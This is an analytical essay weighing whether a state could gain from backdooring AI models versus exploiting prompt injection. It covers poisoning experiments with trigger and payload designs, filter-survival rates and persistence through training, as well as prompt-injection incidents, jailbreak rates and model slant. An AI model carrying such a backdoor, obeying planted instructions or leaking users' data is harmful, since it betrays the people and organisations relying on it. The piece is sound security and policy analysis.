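| Speed | Slow to recruit someone, quick to steal a password | Hours or days once the attacker has a working flaw | Usually at least one cycle of training and release |
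| Feedback to the attacker | The documents arrive or they don't | Data or credentials may arrive within hours | Little or none before the trigger fires |
| Cost of failure | Arrest of the recruit, perhaps sanctions | A blocked message or a flaw the attacker can't use again | A long wait wasted, and a scandal if someone traces it |
| Repair by the victim | Remove the access, but the secrets are gone | Days to months, plus replacing stolen credentials | Find the cause, then retrain or replace the model |

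Being able to try again matters a lot. If each malicious email has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a state that sends 40 has about an 87% chance that at least one works. The illustrative backdoor at the start worked about 6% of the time, and the state would learn little from a failure. Real emails aren't independent, since a filter that stops one will probably stop others like it, and somebody at the ministry may get suspicious. But the backdoor's odds would still have to be much better, or the state much more patient, for the backdoor to match repeated emails.

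A state with a known target therefore rarely needs to tamper with the model. The evidence for this is indirect, because EchoLeak had no known victims and the LiteLLM attackers took whatever credentials they found rather than targeting a particular ministry. But the cases show that products used by governments and their suppliers have flaws a state could exploit for this purpose, and that people with far fewer resources than a state can find them.

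An isolated network is a partial exception. An attacker has very few ways to inject prompts into a military planning system that accepts no outside email, but its operators might still bring in a model trained by an outside company, and a backdoor could get inside with it. The backdoored model couldn't send anything back out, so it would be useful for sabotage, such as writing flawed code, but of little use for spying.

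### Can the victim patch its way out?

A good reply to the known-target argument is that a backdoor in the model would survive repairs to any one application. When Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, the flaw disappeared for every customer, and any state relying on it would have had to start again. A backdoor in the model would be present in the email assistant, the coding agent and every other product built on that model.

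The reply is right about individual flaws, but attackers have had little trouble finding new ones. Willison, writing about EchoLeak, says the same type of attack had already appeared in a dozen products. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic previewed an agent called Claude Cowork, researchers showed that a hidden prompt injection could use it to steal a user's files. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, another researcher had already reported the underlying weakness in Anthropic's chat product. @IT describes a test in which AI agents at more than 100 companies obeyed instructions hidden in fake error reports. Sentry, whose software delivered the reports, blocked one pattern but didn't attempt a general fix.

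Models' tendency to obey instructions in the wrong place, such as an email or web page, is a flaw that already follows them from one application to the next, and no state had to plant it. A backdoor would add secrecy, because developers know about prompt injection and work to reduce it, whereas only the state that chose a backdoor's trigger would know it. If developers ever make their models reliably ignore such instructions, application attacks will get harder and backdoors will look more attractive by comparison.

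A backdoored model also can't do more than its application allows. If it has no access to the ministry's email, it can't leak it. A block on outgoing data stops a backdoored model from leaking data, just as it stops a model without a backdoor that has been manipulated through an email. The backdoor may be present in a thousand products but useful to the attacker in only a few.

A state can also lose more when a backdoor is discovered than when an application flaw is. A developer that finds a backdoor can withdraw the model from its own service, which removes the backdoor from every product that calls the model there, though copies that customers run on their own machines would take longer to replace. A state that loses one application flaw still has any others it has found.

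The reply is strongest when the state doesn't yet know its targets. An intelligence service can't send a malicious email to a company that doesn't exist yet, or know to target a ministry that will matter to it only after some future crisis. A backdoor could already be in place when the need arises, but only if the new target uses the backdoored model and the developer hasn't replaced that model by then.

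## How many users and targets could a backdoor reach?

A state that doesn't yet know its targets would want its backdoor in as many places as possible, and a popular model is in a great many. According to the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, tools such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude now have more than a billion users. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind these chatbots.)

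A backdoor could nominally reach everyone who uses the model. It is useful only against a much smaller group, the targets that the state cares about and where the model has enough access to do harm. The table starts from the published figure of one billion users, and all its other numbers are illustrative.

| Step | People left |
|---|---|
| People who use AI chatbots | 1,000,000,000 |
| One in five uses the backdoored model | 200,000,000 |
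| One in 1,000 of those works somewhere the state cares about | 200,000 |
| One in ten of those gives the model the access the payload needs | 20,000 |
| One in 20 of those meets the trigger | 1,000 |
| One in ten of those produces something the state can use | 100 |

The nominal reach here is 200 million people and the useful reach is 100. That may still be enough if the 100 include engineers at a central bank or a missile manufacturer. Doubling the model's share of users would double the useful reach to 200. The useful reach would rise to 500, with no new users, if half of the people in jobs that interest the attacker gave the model access to their files and code, instead of one in ten. So the spread of agents, which need that access to do their work, matters at least as much to an attacker as the number of people who chat with the model.

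The state can also raise the odds that an agent encounters the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne suppose that Chinese intelligence has insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies, who could slip a secret phrase into chosen files. An insider who can edit a company's code could write the bug himself, but with the backdoor, the bug appears to be the agent's mistake and not his.

### What each payload needs

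A backdoor that inserts flawed code works only if the model writes software that somebody runs. The attacker still has to find the flaw and break in through it.

A backdoor payload can leak secret data only if the model has access to that data and a way to send it out. Few users give a model both, and those who do are already exposed to prompt injection.

A backdoor that slants a model's advice only requires someone to read it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence analysts whose AI systems underestimate an adversary's strength, and about policymakers whose briefings favour a foreign government. A state could target millions of voters or one national security adviser. In both cases it would have trouble telling whether the advice had changed any decisions, since people have many other reasons for what they decide.

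The backdoored drone needs the smallest reach, perhaps a single type of aircraft. The attacker also has unusually good control of the trigger, which can be a mark that its army paints on its own vehicles. But the mark is useless before a war, and any other army that learns of it can copy it. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. This is evidence of heavy investment, but not of how many weapons rely on a model that an outsider could have tampered with.

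| Payload | Smallest reach that could pay off | Access the model needs | What the attacker must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | One important system | Permission to write code that somebody runs | Find the flaw and exploit it |
| Leaked data | One official or engineer | The secret and a route out | Receive the data unnoticed |
| Slanted advice | One decision-maker, or a large public | None beyond a reader | Hope the reader acts on it |
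| Failure of a military system | One type of weapon | Control of part of the weapon | Show the trigger in combat |

A chatbot with a billion users is therefore well suited only to giving the public slanted advice. The other payloads depend on where the model is deployed and what it is allowed to do there.

### Could one coding agent compromise an economy?

Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 story, in which the payload is flawed code, depends on very wide reach. They assume that AI writes about 95% of new code at top American technology companies. For comparison, they cite company figures of 25% to 30%, which are already out of date. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Cherny is hardly typical, since he works at an AI company and uses a tool he created, but the trend is clear enough that 95% by 2028 looks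 plausible for top American technology companies.

The assumption about market share is weaker. The story begins with "a handful of coding agents" writing most American code, but when the developer discovers the backdoor in one of them, everybody has to distrust nearly all the code from the previous nine months. Both can be true only if one agent dominates the others. If five agents had equal shares, the backdoored one would write 19% of new code.

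Even with a smaller market share, a backdoored agent could still reach many large organisations. Imagine a bank with 50 software teams, each choosing independently among five equally popular agents, one of which is backdoored. The chance that no team picks the backdoored agent is 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000. Real banks often buy one product for everybody, so many of them would avoid the backdoor. But a bank that lets its teams choose would almost certainly have the backdoored agent somewhere, and one team using it may be enough for the attacker if that team looks after the login system.

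The story also assumes that code review fails. The bugs are subtle ones, such as race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Nobody gets suspicious because the rate of bugs stays within the normal range for AI-written software. But in the same story, Chinese agencies exploit a "surge in vulnerabilities". The rate could rise and still be within the normal range, but not by very much.

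Suppose a company accepts 5,000 changes from its coding agent in nine months. If an ordinary agent leaves a serious flaw in 2% of changes and the backdoor adds one in another 0.2%, the company gets 100 accidental flaws and 10 planted ones. If testing and review catch 80% of both kinds, 20 accidental flaws and two planted ones remain. These figures are illustrative, but accidental flaws will far outnumber planted ones whenever the attacker keeps the flaw rate within the normal range.

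The best reason to plant flaws anyway is that the attacker knows what they look like. It can search for that pattern across thousands of organisations, whereas it has to discover accidental flaws one system at a time. This advantage shrinks as AI tools get better at finding accidental flaws. The search also requires some way to examine the target's software, or at least to test it from outside.

Code review may get better or worse as agents write more code. If a backdoored model also reviews the code it writes, it might let through the flaws it inserted. A model from another developer wouldn't share the backdoor, though it could still miss a subtle bug.

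The story's broad trigger could fire in the developer's own tests. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring both an American codebase and something the developer wouldn't normally test, such as a particular company's name. But the backdoor would then affect only the named companies, which could explain how it stays secret for nine months in the story but not how it damages the whole economy. An attack on a few dozen chosen companies is much more plausible and would still be serious.

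### What has the Pravda network achieved?

The Pravda network is the best-documented attempt to place text where AI models will find it. It gives some idea of what a state can achieve with slanted text and no access to a developer, although it isn't a backdoor because it has no secret trigger. The network's sites produce little of their own. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

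According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers.

A peer-reviewed audit the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 8%, and most of those answers treated the claim as unverified or disputed. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

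Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to very specific questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia that only Pravda had written about. The researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void.

The 2026 audits disagree just as much. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with a data void, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR made 30 queries and got Pravda as a source twice, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

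Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on 50 stories from a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* reports that 16.6% of answers used the outlet's material in a way that could help spread it, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims. OpenAI replied that its model in the test was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

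Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of questions. The 70% comes from questions chosen because good answers were hard to find, while the questions behind the 5% included several claims that major news organisations had already debunked. The audits also count different things, since a chatbot can cite a site while warning the reader about it. Together they suggest that the propaganda works well on topics with few reliable sources and poorly elsewhere.

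Useful reach then depends on how many people ask about data voids. The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplied survey data on chatbot use by each country's population, used Google searches to estimate interest in Ukraine, and applied further estimates for the number and influence of the answers. An error at any step carries through to the total. Even an accurate total would not measure how many people changed their minds.

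### Live search or training?

These audits mostly concern what chatbots find when they search the web. A new page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, but a developer can easily exclude a site from search results without changing the model. GDI proposes an exclusion list that changes as new sites appear.

Influencing a model through its training data would be more useful to an attacker, because the effect would carry over into products that don't search the web. Some developers already try to prevent this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the language model's developers removed the Pravda domains, along with other outlets under EU sanctions, from its training data. But a list of domains can't catch everything. NDR's journalists warn that the network also uses platforms such as Wikipedia, which few developers would want to exclude.

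The strongest evidence of an effect through training concerns ordinary state media, not Pravda. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, report six studies, including a search for state-coordinated text in open training data, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models. According to UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web*, chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and similar patterns appeared across 37 countries with different levels of media control.

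Messing, one of the researchers, says the team ran its audits in 2023 and 2024. A later check found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than older ones. Completing a phrase doesn't show that a model's answers support its message, but newer models are clearly still memorising the material.

This evidence qualifies Banerjee's view that no attack on pretraining data has produced a meaningful political slant. He may be right about deliberate attacks, but a government can apparently slant a model somewhat just by controlling its own press for years. The slant is strongest in that country's language, so it mostly affects the government's own citizens. A foreign ministry that works in English would be much less exposed.

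### Models from the state's own companies

If a company under a state's own jurisdiction publishes a popular open-weight model, the state doesn't need to break into a foreign developer. The company controls every stage of training, so a government with enough influence over it could plant a backdoor and test it before release. Once people had downloaded the model, not even the company could recall their copies.

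China is best placed to do this because its companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that this model, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026.

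Price also gives businesses that don't need the best model a good reason to choose DeepSeek V4 Pro. When CAISI tested it in April 2026, it was about eight months behind the American frontier, but it cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

However, a state can't count on a backdoored model becoming popular, even if it is capable. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but CAISI found that people downloaded it only a tenth as often in its first month as they had DeepSeek R1 in its first month. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and some people download a model repeatedly without ever using it.

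The useful reach is harder to estimate, and probably much lower than the downloads suggest. A defence ministry that worries about Chinese espionage is among the least likely organisations to run a Chinese model, and China would be the obvious suspect if something went wrong. The ministry's suppliers may be less careful, or may not know which model is inside a product they bought. It is also uncertain whether a backdoor would survive the further training that many buyers do.

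CAISI's evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When evaluators used a common technique for getting past refusals, the same model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

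None of this is evidence of a backdoor. A weakness that any criminal can exploit gives China no special advantage, and poor safety training explains it well enough. The results for GLM-5.2 support this explanation. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded, and if the weakness were Chinese policy, one of the country's best models should have it too. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to say so, but the tests are specific enough to take seriously.

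The slant is different, because Chinese law requires something like it. It is also much stronger in Chinese than in English. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Russia may have an even stronger tool in its own market. Centrum.cz reports that Alice, the assistant from Russia's Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian.

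### Does DeepSeek write worse code for people Beijing dislikes?

The finding that most resembles a backdoor comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Researchers gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied the description of the customer. One version might say that the code was for a financial institution in Taiwan, and another would name no customer. These details were irrelevant to the task, so they shouldn't have affected the code.

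The researchers tried 121 descriptions and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model scored the security of each answer. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and measured against those scores, the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With no added description, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, it did so 27.2% of the time. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the rounded figures give about 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write any code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer, while Western models almost never refused.

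The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each description had 250 answers, from fifty tasks with five tries each, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers. If the 19% also rests on 250 answers, it means about 48. That gap is a little over twice the sampling error, and chance alone could easily produce one or two gaps as large among 121 descriptions. This calculation is rough because five answers to the same task aren't really independent. Chance is a less plausible explanation for why several of the groups Beijing is most hostile to had the same effect.

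Even if the effect is real, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply with these rules may teach it to associate certain names with something bad. The model might then do worse work whenever those names appear. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow thing changes a model's behaviour elsewhere.

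The choice of victims also makes sabotage an odd explanation. An industrial control system in Tibet most likely belongs to a Chinese operator, so a deliberate backdoor with this trigger would put flaws in China's own infrastructure. And a state that wanted to break into Uyghur organisations would surely want the trigger to add more than eight flaws in a hundred, when the model already leaves 19 without it.

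CrowdStrike's result shows that a few irrelevant words can change the quality of a model's code without the user noticing. An attacker who planted such an effect could plausibly claim it was accidental. But CrowdStrike found the pattern by testing topics it guessed would matter to Beijing, and an outsider would find it much harder to guess an arbitrary phrase.

### What wide reach costs the attacker

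Each time a backdoor activates, somebody may notice, so a broad trigger adds risk by activating for people the attacker doesn't care about. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each activation has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to discovery. The state can then expect about 10,000 activations before somebody finds the backdoor, whether the trigger is broad or narrow. If a broad trigger reaches a useful target in only one activation in 1,000, the state gets about ten useful activations. If a narrow trigger does so half the time, the state gets about 5,000, assuming it has that many targets.

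Even after the backdoor is discovered, flawed code that customers have already installed stays in place until somebody replaces it, which is why the 2028 story ends with so much code being rewritten. But the attacker would have to exploit the flaws quickly, because every defender would now be looking for them too.

Banerjee describes how a backdoor could reach more targets without further effort by the state. If millions of agents run on the same backdoored model and exchange messages, one triggered agent could pass the trigger to the next, like a computer worm. He presents this as a quick idea that he hasn't fully tested. Such spread would turn a narrow backdoor into a broad one, and the state might lose control of where it fired. A monitoring team might also spot a strange phrase moving between millions of agents.

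The attacking state's own people may end up using the flawed software, because the trigger controls where the model writes a flaw but not who later runs the program. American programmers maintain free software that companies worldwide use, including Chinese companies, so a backdoor that fires on American code could reach a bank in Shanghai or an ally's power grid. Chinese developers also collect American models' coding answers in bulk for distillation, so they might train their own models on flawed code. Any other government or criminal group that discovers the flaws can also exploit them against either side.

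A backdoor in a model from one of the state's own companies could do more damage at home, because many of the model's first users are there. If the backdoor were proven, it would also threaten the company's value, which for China's Z.ai had reached about $65 billion by July 2026, roughly ten times its value when it listed in January, according to CAISI. Foreign customers would then doubt every other Chinese model.

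The state could try to protect itself by quietly repairing the flawed code in its own banks and ministries. But the people doing the repairs would have to know what to look for, and a foreign intelligence service that noticed the unexplained repairs could use them to identify the flaws.

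## Would a planted backdoor survive training and fire when needed?

A popular model gives a state wide reach only if the backdoor in it works. For a state with no inside access, six things must all go right:

1. The planted material gets into the developer's training data.
2. The model learns the behaviour from it.
3. The behaviour survives the rest of training.
4. The target uses that model while the developer still offers it.
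5. The trigger appears in the target's work.
6. The payload achieves something there before anyone stops it.

If any of these steps fails, the others are useless. The most relevant experiments each cover only some of the steps, and all of them used models far smaller than frontier models.

### Getting past the filters

Before training, developers strip menus and other clutter from the web pages they collect and discard text that looks like spam or nonsense. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would survive these steps. They studied comments on other people's websites, working on saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites or users.

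The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies nearly all the text in several well-known training datasets. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced comments with planted ones, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them then passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

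At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset, but Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this. Online advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but that text never reached the crawler's output. A state can also run its own websites, as with Russia's Pravda network, though a developer that recognises one of them can drop the whole site.

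These filters came from open datasets, mainly Dolma 3. Frontier developers keep their filters private, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate for a frontier model would be higher or lower.

Poisoned text may also have to survive rephrasing, because some training datasets contain web text that a language model has reworded. Graf and colleagues found that rephrasing eliminated the less natural kinds of poison, including planted gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the planted claims that read like ordinary opinion. A human reviewer would also find natural-sounding poison harder to spot.

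### Are 250 documents enough?

The best-known poisoning experiment used "sudo" as the trigger for gibberish output. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

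The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found that training a model on more text did not make it harder to backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, in which case the attacker's work would grow with the dataset.

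Banerjee and Aarne take the experiments by Souly and colleagues to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. That may be right, but it goes well beyond the evidence. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

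The figures of 250 documents and 190,000 comment pages don't together establish that one determined person could poison a frontier model. The poisoned documents in the 72 models averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words. Rephrasing also removes some kinds of poison, including gibberish.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset when Souly and colleagues poisoned post-training data. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo that made the model answer in German. The backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. If that holds for the private datasets of frontier developers, a recruit at a data contractor wouldn't have to alter many examples.

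### What later training removes

The 72 models show that a model can learn a backdoor, but none of them went through post-training, so they don't show whether a finished product would still have it. Souly and colleagues tested persistence separately, and people quote those results much less often than the 250-document figure.

In one test, researchers gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Once the model had learned this almost perfectly, they continued training it on clean text. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears, slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data, but they couldn't establish why.

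They also simulated alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave acceptably, using examples of German questions answered in English to discourage the model from writing German. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor through customisation, 50 to 100 examples sharply reduced the attack success rate, with 100 bringing it below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a similar treatment with more examples reduced it almost to zero.

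This test favoured the defender, because the examples opposed exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A developer that doesn't know about the backdoor could write such examples only by luck. Developers do train their models heavily against some behaviours, above all giving dangerous help, so a backdoor that switches off refusals has to survive training that opposes it. A backdoor that adds a bug to somebody's login system may not face any such training. Souly and colleagues describe earlier results by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that fit this explanation. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, while most that removed refusals did not.

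The older evidence that backdoors survive training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude models to carry backdoors, including one that made the model write vulnerable code. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Training on examples of good behaviour was the most effective remedy, and it worked best on small models.

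*Sleeper Agents* made it hard to assume that safety training removes backdoors planted earlier. But the researchers had full control of the model and inserted the backdoors directly, as an insider might. A foreign service posting text on the web would have to hope that a developer collects it.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation much closer to the foreign service's. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used only clean data to post-train each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, which could give the attacker control of the user's machine.

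The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was text that occurs naturally in the target's setting, here an AI company's name in a file path. The other was a string of characters that ordinary text never contains, so the attacker has to get it into something the agent reads. The researchers ran every test prompt 32 times and measured both the share of prompts that produced the payload at least once and the share of all tries that produced it. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

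| Model size (parameters) | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Natural trigger, per try | Injected trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Injected trigger, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of tries. They also did as well as clean models on tests of ability. A developer that ran only routine tests would probably have released the largest poisoned agent.

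Post-training made the backdoor fire on more prompts. After pretraining alone, the 4-billion-parameter models responded to the injected trigger on only 0.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries. That rose to 13.1% after they trained on worked examples of an agent's job. The researchers think the models had already learned the association but didn't yet know how to act as agents. Later stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, changed the results only slightly.

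Two differences may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier alignment test, in which a few dozen examples badly damaged a backdoor. The post-training in this experiment didn't target the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues also used about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate, 2,000 times as many as the famous 250.

With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model responded to the injected trigger on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, compared with 20% for a matching model with the full dose. There was only one run at each dose, and an intermediate dose gave an even lower figure, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. But the backdoor clearly became much weaker without disappearing.

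So the "250 documents" and "92.7%" figures shouldn't be combined. If comments got through at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, placing 2,500 would take about two million attempts, and placing 500,000 would take nearly 400 million. This comparison is rough, because the poisoned documents were longer than comments and a state has other ways to publish text. Still, the larger campaign would be difficult to hide from website owners, even if nobody guessed its purpose.

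### If the attacker can't reach the target

The natural trigger worked about 28 times as often per try as the injected one at the largest size. It also worked just as well with file paths the model had never seen in training, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the exact text on the target's computers. This is the most worrying result in the experiment, because a state with no access to the target can rely on the target's ordinary work to supply the trigger.

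Part of the gap comes from the tasks, though. The tests of the natural trigger asked the agent to set something up on a computer, where downloading and running a program is fairly normal. The tests of the injected trigger used unrelated jobs, such as checking files, and Hu and colleagues deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the task. An agent may simply be more willing to produce the payload when it fits the task.

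The state also has to choose a natural trigger long in advance, because when it publishes the poison it must know which words will appear in the work of its later targets. If it picks the name of a ministry, the backdoor will also fire for contractors, journalists and students whose files contain that name. The trigger in the experiment was the name of an AI company. That company's staff would be the people most likely to encounter such a trigger, and if the company were also the model's developer, they might well encounter it before release.

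With an injected trigger, the state can plant the backdoor now, choose a target two years later, and then try to get the trigger string into something the target's agent reads. This suits a state that doesn't yet know its targets, which is the case where a backdoor seemed most useful. But the state then needs a way to reach the target, and even with one, the payload appeared in only 1.8% of tries.

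More tries would help only with some prompts, because the successes were concentrated in a minority of them. Over 32 tries, the backdoor produced the payload at least once for 10.5% of prompts, compared with the 44% or so expected if every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try. If the string turns up in the wrong sort of task, repeating it may achieve nothing.

An attacker who can put a trigger string in front of an agent can also put an instruction there, which is ordinary prompt injection and requires no poisoning. The backdoor's one advantage would be that a meaningless string doesn't look like an instruction, so it could get past a filter that searches for instructions. At the moment, that seems a small advantage for so much preparation.

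After the backdoor fires, its payload still has to work. In a sample of payloads produced by the natural trigger, an AI judge rated 98.5% as commands that would run as written. But the researchers only counted commands that the agents wrote, and many real agents work inside a restricted environment or ask a person before running anything risky. Hu and colleagues recommend both as defences. A command that downloads an unknown program is among the easier ones to block.

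### Backdoors inherited from a supplier

A state that plants a backdoor through one of its own companies avoids the web filters, but the backdoor still has to survive the further training other firms do when they build on the model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

Firms do build products this way. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a model from the American coding company Cursor. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, and trained it a good deal further. Nobody has suggested that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but the example shows that a Chinese model can end up inside a Western coding tool without the tool's users having chosen that model.

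The researchers backdoored three models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to make the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They then trained each model as an innocent buyer would, first on clean examples of coding work and then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They also made a second version of each model, with the backdoor strengthened before the buyer's training.

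| Model size (parameters) | Version | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Basic | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Basic | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Basic | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

The basic backdoors started with an attack success rate of 100%, so training on clean examples removed most of the effect. Reinforcement learning then removed almost nothing more. In another version of the test, the rate for the basic 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 tests, so the rise could easily be chance, but the buyer's reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have helped remove the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* had found something similar with reinforcement learning for safety.

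The buyer might also have noticed that the model had become worse at coding. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 software problems before the researchers inserted the backdoor and 20 afterwards, and the buyer's training didn't restore the lost ability. No supplier could sell many copies of a coding model this impaired. Hu and colleagues saw no such loss when they poisoned pretraining, so a backdoor doesn't have to cause one, but a state would need a less damaging method than this one.

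Zhan and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew what kind of work the buyer's agent would do and which software would surround it, although the attacker never saw the buyer's training data. A supplier could guess that much about a buyer who makes coding tools, but would have more trouble with a buyer whose purpose is unusual, such as a defence contractor that adapts a model for its own classified systems.

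A supplier that tests its backdoor before release can also imitate the buyer's training to see whether the backdoor survives. An outsider who plants poisoned text on the web can't run that test on the real model.

### Bigger models and harder payloads

The largest model Hu and colleagues trained had 4 billion parameters. They found no sign that the effect was levelling off with size, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they say they lacked the computing power to confirm this.

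Other experiments make the extrapolation look less reliable. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean post-training, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the slant, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The supplier experiment showed no steady trend with model size, because the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than both the smaller and the larger model.

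These results don't directly contradict each other, because a slant without a trigger differs from a backdoor. A slant can show up in any answer about the two companies, so ordinary training may gradually remove it. Clean training data never contains a rare trigger, so it gives the model no reason to change how it responds to one. This explanation is only a guess. Larger models seem to learn planted behaviour at least as easily as smaller ones, and Banerjee and Aarne cite another study in which larger models learned it faster. It is much less clear whether they also retain it.

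Frontier training differs in other ways that outsiders can't easily reproduce. Hu and colleagues point out that developers increasingly add a stage focused on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. The researchers don't know how this stage would affect a backdoor.

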